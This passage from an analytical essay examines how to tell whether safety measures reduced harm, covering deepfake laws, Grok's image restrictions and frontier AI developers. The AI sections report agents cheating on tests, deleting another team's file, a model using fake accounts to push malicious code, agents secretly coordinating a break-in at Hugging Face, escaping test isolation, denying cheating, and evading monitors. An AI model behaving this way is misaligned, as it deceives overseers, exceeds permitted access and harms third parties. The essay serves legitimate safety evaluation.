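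The timing on Website A also fits badly, because posts began to exceed the synthetic control in mid-March, six weeks before the vote. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required many websites to assess the risk of illegal content by 16 March. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the calculation to that date, the average gap hardly changed, so the calculation does not show which law mattered, if either did. An incident also took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote.

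The study also ended before the whole law was in force. The criminal ban applied from May 2025, but *It Takes a Forum* (2026) points out that platforms did not have to remove reported images until 19 May 2026. The results are therefore little evidence of the removal duty's effect. Website A seems to ignore removal requests, and its equipment appears to be in Belize, so an American law may have less effect there than on a large American platform. Indicator expected the duty to reduce fake nudes on X, which already removed images when victims complained under copyright law, but doubted that the duty covered bikini pictures.

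### Whether users moved elsewhere

X's restrictions deserve less credit if users then made the same images elsewhere. None of the counts of Grok's images on X can show whether this happened, because they leave out other sites.

After Reddit banned its main community for fake pornography in February 2018, many members moved to MrDeepfakes, as Ding and colleagues describe. When MrDeepfakes closed in 2025, some of its users probably joined the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied. But people who had posted on MrDeepfakes are unlikely to account for all the growth. Website A gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than expected, or over 2,500 in 23 weeks, whereas an earlier study had counted only 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes. Some of the 2,500 may be returning users counted twice, or people who had previously only looked at images. Still, newcomers seem to have been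 arriving too, and anyone comparing totals could easily mistake their arrival for displacement.

After X's restrictions in January 2026, the obvious alternative was Grok's web version, which Futurism notes stayed free and continued to produce much more explicit images than the account on X. That doesn't show that users switched to it. Verified users' share rose from 22 percent to nearly all, but this doesn't show that people bought subscriptions to keep making images, because the share would have risen in the same way if everyone else had stopped. xAI runs both X and the website, so it could settle both points by checking whether requests on the website or new subscriptions jumped on the days of the restrictions.

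Restrictions on Grok probably displace only some users to other tools, judging by Fontana and colleagues' data. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, most of whom had only one case. But 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 percent of the cases, and the nine most active for 20 percent. Repeat requesters seem likely to look for another tool, while people who joined in once because the trend was popular on X may not bother. However, the users in the data remained active after the restrictions, so they may be more determined than those who took part in January.

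An image that moves to a private website may also do a different amount of harm. It no longer appears under the victim's own post, where her friends and colleagues would see it, but it may be more explicit, and its maker can still share it later. Counting both images equally could therefore understate or overstate what a restriction achieved.

Laws that target only one stage can leave similar gaps. *It Takes a Forum* found that forum users knew the American law covers platforms and people who share images, but not those who only request them or teach others to make them. The European Union has gone further by banning AI "nudification" tools. Vergnolle reports that the ban began to apply in the first week of December 2026. To find out whether the ban works, researchers will need counts from before that week, covering chatbots, specialised apps and forums, and similar counts from countries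 outside the Union.

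## Frontier AI developers and harms that are rare or have never happened

Researchers could count millions of Grok's images, but no AI catastrophe has happened at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or any other developer of the most advanced models, known as frontier models. All three companies use alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends. They also restrict access to some models and publish safety frameworks, policies that list dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. These measures may have prevented a catastrophe, or the models may not yet be able to cause one.

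### Limited capability as a rival explanation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, favours the second explanation for Anthropic. The company had argued that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour or reasoning that conflicts with the developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

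The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Some examples found only in that version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given limited capability as a reason for low risk from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because later evidence had shown that it could not do the research in key fields. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. That evidence included a small survey about use of the model, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

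This explanation weakens as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the risk from July's models as low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Anthropic's own case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends its low rating for misalignment risk with eight claims. It breaks the risk into three factors: how likely a kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Alignment training should reduce the first factor, limited capability keeps the second small, and monitoring should reduce the third.

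The same low risk can come from any of the three. In this invented example, all three developers have a risk of 0.1 percent today. The last column shows what happens when models improve until misalignment would cause a catastrophe half the time if nothing stopped it.

| What keeps the risk low | Chance of misalignment | Chance it causes a catastrophe if nothing stops it | Share the safeguards fail to stop | Risk today | Risk with more capable models |
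|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 0.2% | 50% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Limited capability | 50% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Safeguards | 50% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The three developers would almost certainly have the same clean record today, but one of them is heading for disaster.

Besides capability, Anthropic argues that severe misalignment across many situations would have shown up in earlier models or in its tests, though it is less confident about misalignment that appears only in special circumstances. It also argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try many times to do serious harm, and that its monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If monitoring has a 10 percent chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, and the chance falls to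 zero if all 30 happen where there is no monitoring.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. Its models had unintended internet access in many security tests and broke into real systems in a few. Anthropic discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs. It bases this on tests in which models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail without this one. The credit it gives its safeguards therefore also depends on the models' limited capability. A more capable model may be better at evading monitors, so the last row of the table is optimistic.

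### The arithmetic of a clean record

A lab-year is one developer working for one year. If every lab-year has an independent chance p of a catastrophe, the chance of none in n lab-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which n lab-years would pass without a catastrophe only 5 percent of the time. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 3.0, so the limit is about 3/n.

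Five developers that have each gone four years without a catastrophe have 20 lab-years between them. The limit is 3/20, or 15 percent, and the exact formula gives 14 percent. If each developer's annual risk were that high, there would be a 53 percent chance each year that at least one of the five caused a catastrophe, yet their record could not rule it out. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, they would need 300 lab-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years each. The risk would also have to stay the same throughout, although a model from 2022 is a poor guide to one from 2026. This arithmetic cannot be used for human extinction, because anyone alive to count would always find that it had not happened.

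Comparing developers takes far longer. Suppose a safeguard halves the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of lab-years they need in each group is then approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.005, this is 7.85 × 0.014875 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,700 developer-years in each group. Ten developers, five with the safeguard and five without, would need 940 years, during which they would cause about 70 catastrophes.

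The same problem affects an accidental lapse in a safeguard, even though it resembles a natural experiment. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, had had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then revised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons for the worse, though the risk stayed at "low". No catastrophe followed, but eleven months at one developer is only 0.9 lab-years, so the upper limit is 3 ÷ 0.9, or more than three catastrophes a year. Anthropic could learn more by comparing the number of dangerous answers its models gave during the gap with the numbers from the months before and after.

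Restricted releases are just as hard to credit. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software. It launched a model of the same class for general use in June. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists the delay among safety steps that were costly to the company. The cost is some evidence that the company was sincere, but not that the delay prevented an attack. Any repairs made in those two months would also have protected people against other developers' models, so a comparison between Anthropic and its rivals would miss part of the benefit. An investigator could learn more by listing the flaws that the selected organisations fixed before June and checking how often attackers later tried to use the same flaws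 elsewhere.

Amodei also says that Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The credit for blocking an attempt depends on how likely it was to succeed otherwise. Blocking a hundred attempts that each had a one in a thousand chance of success prevents 0.1 attacks on average, while blocking ten that each had a one in ten chance prevents one. Nobody outside the company can tell which example is closer to what happened.

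### Cheating as a substitute for catastrophe

Researchers can assess the safety of self-driving cars sooner by counting minor collisions than by counting injuries, and counting how often AI models cheat might similarly help them assess the risk of catastrophes sooner. Distinguishing a cheating rate of 8 percent from one of 4 percent takes about 550 independent test runs per model, which a laboratory can do quickly.

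The security company Gray Swan measures cheating by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It counts an agent as cheating if, for example, it tampers with the scoring or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. These are some of the results that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed for 20 models in December 2026:

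| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are averages over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore come from a single scenario, but the 54.8-point gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash requires differences in at least 14 scenarios.

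Google made both of those models, so a policy it applied equally across the company cannot explain the gap. The newer model may have had better training, or it may have been capable enough to finish honestly where the older one could not. Age doesn't fully explain such differences, because Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, and Gray Swan dates the two only six days apart. Comparing models seems a better way to credit alignment training than comparing developers.

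The developer still seems to matter somewhat. Faisal notes that the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI or Anthropic. If those companies had made ten of the 20 models, a random order would put their models in all of the top seven places about once in 650 tries. The real chance is higher, because models from one company often share training data and methods and so are not independent.

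For other safeguards, the company is the natural unit of comparison, because a developer uses some models internally without ever releasing them, and its monitoring and computer security cover many models at once. METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessments of one model at its release.

The test setting can change the cheating rate as much as the choice of model does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that stricter instructions reduced the average cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Each model faced the same tasks with and without the stricter instructions, so most of the fall can be attributed to the instructions. Stricter instructions still carry a risk, because four of the models cheated more under them.

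Agents can also behave worse in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, 94 percent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. Many copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A developer whose agents behave well when working alone may therefore have little protection once thousands of them work together.

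A low rate can also mean that a model recognised the test. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about whether the newer models were better trained or more aware of being tested. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from learning the answers but not from noticing that a scenario looks artificial. Testers could vary how realistic the scenarios are and see whether models cheat more in the realistic ones. If they do, alignment training deserves less credit than the headline figure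 suggests.

Even an accurate cheating rate helps estimate the risk of catastrophe only if the two are linked. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake will cause worse trouble when more is. This suspicion is reasonable because both involve ignoring what the user wanted. But an agent that deletes a file to finish a chore may be careless, and carelessness alone is unlikely to lead to some of the dangers Anthropic lists, such as a model secretly sabotaging safety research.

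The absence of catastrophes at other developers is a further reason for caution. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in more than half of their runs, and neither has caused a catastrophe. If good behaviour were the only thing preventing today's models from causing a disaster, the worst-behaved models might be expected to have caused one by now. Limited capability more easily explains why they haven't, though they have had little time, and other safeguards may have prevented harm.

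### Nineteen incidents at OpenAI

Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Anthropic published an assessment of four in September. The two lists measure different things, so their counts can't be used to compare how safe the two companies' agents are.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cases published | 19 by 16 October 2026 | 4 by 9 September 2026 |
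| What the list covers | Misbehaviour by agents | Unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems |
| When they happened | Mostly May or June 2026 | One in January 2026, all by the end of July |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) does not cover lesser misbehaviour or the Mythos 5 case at the AI Security Institute. OpenAI's total would shrink under the same definition, but finding out by how much would require sorting its published cases one by one.

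Anthropic's count also grew as the company looked harder. It found three incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). That scan missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident there in August while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The fourth incident happened in January, so anyone ranking the companies in July would have missed it. OpenAI's cases were concentrated in May and June, which may reflect new models, a burst of testing, or closer investigation of those months.

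Dividing by exposure would not be straightforward either, because the 481 million transcripts include many in which the model had no chance to reach the internet. Four in 481 million is therefore not a meaningful rate of break-ins. A fair comparison would count similar incidents over the same months, divide them by the hours that agents spent with comparable access and tasks, and treat each model separately. The companies would also have to search equally hard for incidents and follow the same rule for publishing them, because otherwise the most candid company may rank last.

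Differences in disclosure alone can reverse the ranking of two developers. In a hypothetical case, developer A has 24 incidents in a million hours of agent work and publishes 19 of them, while developer B has 40 in the same number of hours and publishes 4. A's true incident rate is 40 percent lower than B's, but its published rate is almost five times as high.

Reports from users do not depend on a developer's candour, but they have other gaps. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. An AI model rated 121 of them as severe and 79 percent as negligible or minor. Nobody has verified the reports, and a popular product will attract more of them even if its agents behave better. People are also unlikely to post about an agent that successfully misled them.

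### What happened with safeguards off

The most serious known incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products for the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored.

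No break-in on this scale is known from ordinary use of OpenAI's products. The safeguards were not the only thing that differed, though, so they may not be the reason.

| | Hacking test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Some safeguards off | Break-in at Hugging Face | No public record |
| Safeguards on | No public record | No known break-in on this scale |

In the test, OpenAI ran a great many agents at once on hacking tasks. Most users do neither, so their agents might not have tried to break into Hugging Face even without safeguards. To measure the safeguards' effect, OpenAI would have to compare runs of the same tasks with and without them. It could run the tasks in a sealed simulation, switch the safeguards on for a random half of the runs, and count attempted break-ins in each half. Repeating this with ordinary tasks would show whether the safeguards also matter when nobody has asked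 for hacking.

The agents were capable of a large break-in, so limited capability cannot explain why ordinary use has not produced one. Safeguards, the choice of tasks or the agents' inclinations may have prevented it, or one may have happened without anybody noticing. Limited capability may still be the main reason why much larger harms have not happened.

Anthropic's four incidents raise a similar difficulty. They happened in hacking tests without the safeguards of its released models, and Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access. An agent that believes nothing is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic at first told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up, but Mowshowitz notes that it later walked the letter back. Testing the same model with and without this false assurance would show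 how much the belief mattered.

The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to announce in August that it would slow model development and overhaul its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). If OpenAI has fewer incidents next year, a before-and-after comparison will make the overhaul seem responsible for the whole decrease, although part of it may only be a return to normal after an exceptionally bad July. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not solve this, because the same events led Anthropic to begin searching its own records.

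### Laboratories are not independent

The rare-event arithmetic treats every lab-year as a separate trial, but the frontier developers have a lot in common, partly by design. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which the company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. If the strategy works and rivals quickly copy a good safeguard, spillover will hide its effect, as it did with early Y2K repairs, and a comparison of developers will find no benefit.

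People also carry methods between organisations. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) announced a move from Anthropic to METR, which evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such moves spread useful knowledge, but they can also spread the same assumptions about where to look for risks. If developers and evaluators rely on similar tests, they may all miss the same flaw. Their agreement that a risk is low is then weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached that conclusion separately.

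Common risks are easy to find in the record. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes how the AI Security Institute also caught both companies' agents taking unauthorised actions online. In another of the institute's tests, all five frontier models cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Several incidents can also share one source, as the insurance claims that followed a supplier's failure did. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner.

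Statisticians can make a rough correction for this. If the outcomes of m developers have a correlation of r, those developers provide about as much information as m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r] independent ones. With five developers and an invented correlation of 0.5, that is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7. Their 20 clean lab-years then count as fewer than 7, and the upper limit on the yearly risk rises from 14 to 36 percent. Nobody can estimate the real correlation for catastrophes until several have happened.

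Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face partly through luck. Counting incidents cannot refute this, because if Anthropic and OpenAI ran exactly the same risk and one such incident occurred, either company would be equally likely to have it.

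## What misled the comparisons and how to check for it

Of the seven cases, only self-driving cars offer strong evidence that a safety measure reduced harm, and the credit in that case belongs to Waymo's driving system as a whole. The other comparisons were misleading for different reasons, and while some overstated the effect of safety measures, others understated it.

| Case | Comparison | Outcome | Exposure measure | Main source of error | Likely direction | Credit the evidence supports |
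|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 repairs | Countries that spent much and countries that spent little | Visible computer failures | None (telephone lines adjusted only the spending) | Spillover | Too little credit | Some for the repairs as a whole, but no usable figure; little for the last part of the spending |
| Hospital infections in England | Units in the programme and units waiting to join | Bloodstream infections | Catheter-days | General trend, early spread of ideas | Too much credit in a before-and-after study, perhaps too little against waiting units | Little for the programme, more for the practices |
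| Computer security | Companies with and without controls; states with and without breach laws | Incidents; identity-theft complaints | Company size; state population in some estimates | Selection, detection effort | Too little credit for controls, unclear for laws | Uncertain for controls, modest for laws |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | Programmers in Italy and in other European countries | Programmers' output | Number of users | Nobody measured harm; some people got round the block | Effect looks too small | None measured |
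| Self-driving cars | Waymo's cars and human drivers | Crashes and injuries | Miles driven | Human benchmark | Either | Strong for the whole system, none for a single practice |
| Grok's images | Grok before and after X's restrictions | Sexualised images | Number of images or conversations | Changing definitions and users | Too much credit | Some fall is likely, but its size is unknown |
| Frontier developers | Developers with different safeguards | Catastrophes, or cheating as a substitute | Lab-years or test runs | Limited capability, too few events | Too much credit | None measurable yet |

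### Which way each error pushes the result

Spillover usually hides a real effect, because the comparison group benefits from the measure too. Italy handled the year-2000 date change as successfully as countries that spent heavily on it, partly because foreign companies had repaired Italian systems. But when a measure shifts harm to the comparison group, the comparison makes the measure look better than it is.

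A general trend can be mistaken for the effect of a measure. *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* describes a phased trial in which a measure seemed to help slightly, but the outcome had also been improving at sites that had not yet introduced it. After the researchers adjusted for time, the estimate pointed towards harm, though it was too imprecise to rule out a benefit.

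A comparison group removes the trend from the estimate, but a strong trend can still make a useful measure look useless. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this the rising tide. Suppose a programme could lower a hospital's infection rate from 4 to 1.5 on its own, but other campaigns have already lowered it to 1.6 by preventing mostly the same infections. The programme then lowers it by only another 0.1, which is correct for this hospital but would underestimate the programme's effect in a hospital that had no other campaigns.

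Copying by the comparison group produces the same pattern as a rising tide, but it starts only after the programme does and spreads from the adopters. A rising tide often starts earlier and also reaches places outside the study. Chen and colleagues describe a British hospital safety programme in which adopters and non-adopters improved equally. Copying was very unlikely because the researchers picked the comparison hospitals afterwards, so those hospitals could not have known they were part of a study.

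Selection can bias the result in either direction. Companies that expect attacks buy more protection, which makes protection look useless. Insurers' safety advice looks effective when they turn away risky customers, because they then pay fewer claims.

Differences in detection effort can also make a measure look better or worse than it is. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury* compares groups of patients whose doctors looked for blood clots with different intensity. Doctors found clots in 5.5 percent of patients when they tested only for a clinical reason, 15.1 percent with a routine scan on day 7, and 20.7 percent with scans twice a week. A hospital that introduced a preventive drug and frequent scans in the same month could therefore record more than three times as many clots as before, even if the real number fell. If it cut back on scans when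 it introduced the drug, the drug would seem to work even if it were useless.

Some outcomes are much less prone to this error than others. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, rank death from any cause as the least prone and complaints such as headaches and fatigue as the most prone. For the same reason, airbag deployments are a better basis for comparing cars than scrapes are.

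### Why "no difference" is easy to misread

In this invented example, adopters either benefit by 12 incidents per million uses or do not benefit at all.

| Situation | Real effect | Error | Measured credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measure does nothing | 0 | None | 0 |
| Rivals copy an effective measure | 12 | Rivals improve by 12 too | 0 |
| Adopters begin to look harder for incidents | 12 | Adopters record 12 that they would have missed | 0 |
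| Adopters bought a useless measure after a spike | 0 | The spike subsides by 12 | 12 |
| The measure works | 12 | None | 12 |

A result of zero is therefore no safer to take at face value than a result of 12. It may even be more likely to mislead, because people tend to look for what inflated a large effect but often stop investigating after a null result. *Body Mass Index as an Example of a Negative Confounder* makes this point about medical research, where a confounder that hides a real effect is easy to overlook.

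Low electricity use also contributed to the quiet start to the year 2000. Umpleby mentions a report that use that night was only a third of normal because so much equipment was switched off. Some power equipment failed, but other plants had enough spare capacity that customers noticed nothing. If the same happened in most countries, well-prepared and badly prepared power companies would have looked alike.

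### Trends before adoption

Researchers can check whether adopters and non-adopters changed by similar amounts before the measure by subtracting the non-adopters' earlier change from the adopters'. The result should be close to zero. One of the pornography forums failed a similar check because its posts had begun to exceed the synthetic control six weeks before the vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because two groups that followed similar trends in the past can still diverge for reasons unrelated to the measure. Roth and colleagues borrow an example from Kahn-Lang and Lang, in which boys and girls grow at about the same pace until 13 and then diverge. A comparison of their heights would pass the check and wrongly credit bar mitzvahs with making boys taller.

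The check also misses many real differences. Suppose a measure does nothing, but adopters and non-adopters have been drifting apart at the same rate before and after adoption. If the data are noisy enough that the check detects the drift only half the time, researchers will also find a "significant" effect of the useless measure half the time, ten times as often as the usual 5 percent standard allows.

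A stricter test assumes that the earlier trends differed greatly unless the data show otherwise. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applied such tests to a well-known study of police protection and car theft in Buenos Aires. The results cast doubt on the published effect, which may have come from differences in trends too small for the ordinary check to detect.

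*Beyond Pretrends* (2026) also warns about comparison groups whose trends suddenly change. Suppose developers A and B both have 30 incidents per million uses every month for a year. A then adds a filter and stays at 30, while B jumps to 40. Difference-in-differences credits the filter with preventing 10 incidents per million uses, although A's rate never changed. That is correct if B's jump came from a new kind of attack on every chatbot, but the filter should get no credit if B had released a bad model.

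The paper recommends comparing the answers that different assumptions give. John Snow's cholera figures do well on this test. The credit is 653 deaths per 100,000 if Lambeth's death rate would otherwise have stayed the same, and 771 if it would have risen like its rival's.

### False adoption dates

Researchers can also repeat the calculation using a false start date, when nothing happened. An effect on that date is a sign that something other than the measure is moving the figures. For Italy's ChatGPT block, setting the start date a week early produced an apparent effect half the size of the one found for the true date, and in the opposite direction.

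Quiggin used a similar idea against the Y2K alarm, using false dates for the danger rather than for the measure. Every leap year since the early 1960s must have caused some wrong date calculations, but nobody had publicised serious trouble. Experts had also warned of failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999, and both days passed quietly. This is fair evidence that people overestimated how badly date errors would hurt them. It is weaker evidence about the repairs, because a leap-year error puts a date out by a day rather than a century, and many organisations had already repaired their systems by 1999.

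### Outcomes the measure could not affect

If a measure seems to reduce a harm that it could not have influenced, something else explains the apparent reduction. Epidemiologists call such a harm a negative control. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for using one. The measure must not affect the negative control, and the suspected error must affect it in the same way that it affects the harm under study. They also advise researchers to state in advance what they will count as no effect.

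In the English hospital programme, infections acquired outside intensive care served as a negative control. The same units recorded these and the infections acquired in intensive care, so a general trend or a change in blood testing should have affected both. The two rates fell in parallel, which is one reason Bion, Richardson and colleagues, in *‘Matching Michigan’*, attribute the improvement mainly to a wider trend. However, only 208 of the 1,092 infections came from outside intensive care, about one per unit over 20 months, so the comparison of the two rates is rough. The programme may also have improved care on other wards, which would break the first condition.

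The second condition is easy to get wrong. Núñez and Matthews describe a study of whether a heart drug caused high potassium levels, which doctors usually discover from a routine blood test. The study used broken bones as its unaffected outcome. People who break a bone go to hospital however closely their doctors monitor them, so this check could not reveal the effect of extra blood tests. Another laboratory result would have been a better unaffected outcome.

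Waymo keeps a large advantage even under a harsh version of the same check. In the insurers' study, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. If Waymo's driving had no influence on this, and the whole difference came from a human benchmark that was too high, lowering the benchmark to match would reduce Waymo's overall advantage from 68 to 47 percent (1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.60). The true correction should be smaller, because smooth braking probably prevents some of these crashes.

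A normal result for the unaffected outcome does not guarantee that the comparison is unbiased either, because two opposite errors can cancel in that outcome (*Negative controls*).

Researchers can also compare rates of the harm before the measure could have worked. Studies of covid vaccines compared infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the first two weeks after vaccination, before antibodies had formed. Any difference in those weeks had to come from differences between the groups or in how they were tested. An AI developer could run the same check in the period between announcing a filter and switching it on.

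### Larger effects from stronger measures

If a measure works, more of it should usually work better. Breach laws mostly fit this pattern, because laws that also required companies to notify a regulator were associated with a larger fall in identity theft than laws that only required them to notify customers. Y2K repairs don't fit it, because Quiggin notes that unprepared schools and small businesses had few problems, if any. However, the benefits of repairs can spill over to those who didn't prepare, which can hide the pattern.

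Other errors can create a pattern that looks like a treatment effect. Recorded blood clots rose step by step as doctors used scans to look harder for them, and someone who did not know about the scans could easily mistake the rise for harm from a treatment.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

No check can rule out every confounder, but researchers can calculate how strong one would have to be to explain a result. In the broker Marsh's data, companies that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. If hardening did nothing, and all the companies that did it were well run but only half of the others were, badly run companies would have to claim about ten times as often as well-run ones to produce that gap. Companies with multi-factor authentication were only 1.44 times less likely to claim, and under the same assumptions badly run companies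 would have to claim a little less than twice as often. Good management could plausibly explain the result for authentication, but probably not the much larger one for hardening.

For difference-in-differences, Roth and colleagues recommend reporting a breakdown value. This is the size of the later divergence that would overturn the conclusion, expressed as a multiple of the biggest divergence before adoption. For newer Italian programmers' accepted changes, the estimate was a rise of 1.2 percentage points for the ChatGPT block and a fall of 0.6 for the false date, so the breakdown value is about 2. Both figures are imprecise, so allowing for chance would lower it. A value of 2 might be reassuring in a calm month, but not if something unusual happened to one country's programmers in the week of the block.

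*Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) also uses the periods before adoption. It calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have had to be to produce each false effect in those periods, and uses the strongest as a benchmark for possible confounding after adoption.

A researcher with two comparison groups can report a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose developer A's incidents fall by 20 per million after it adds a filter. Incidents also fall by 6 per million at a rival popular with hackers and by 2 per million at one that sells mainly to schools. If A's incidents would have fallen by between 2 and 6 per million without the filter, the filter prevented 14 to 18 incidents per million.

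### Testing one system with and without a safeguard

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing the same model twice, once with the safeguard and once without it. The difference in results shows what the safeguard does in the test, and it isn't affected by differences between companies.

The test without safeguards also shows whether a model is capable of the harm they are meant to prevent. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compares four models that were current at the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15 percent of dangerous chemistry requests, but it also knew the least chemistry of the four, answering 45 percent of test questions correctly. OpenAI's o1 refused about as reliably and answered 70 to 75 percent correctly, so its safeguards mattered more. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated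 knowledge from questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer might turn such results into an estimate of harm. Testers try to get dangerous answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long it takes. Experts then estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how much time they would spend, and how likely they would be to succeed. Extra time spent getting around the safeguards makes some people give up and leaves the others less time for the attack itself.

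Suppose the expected number of successful attacks a year is 0.2 without the model, 1.0 with an unprotected model and 0.3 with a protected one. The safeguards should be credited with preventing 0.7 attacks a year, although the protected model still adds 0.1 a year compared with having no model.

The tests can show that a safeguard makes misuse slower and harder for the testers. The 0.7 figure also depends on the experts' guesses about attackers, and on whether the testers are at least as skilled and persistent as real attackers.

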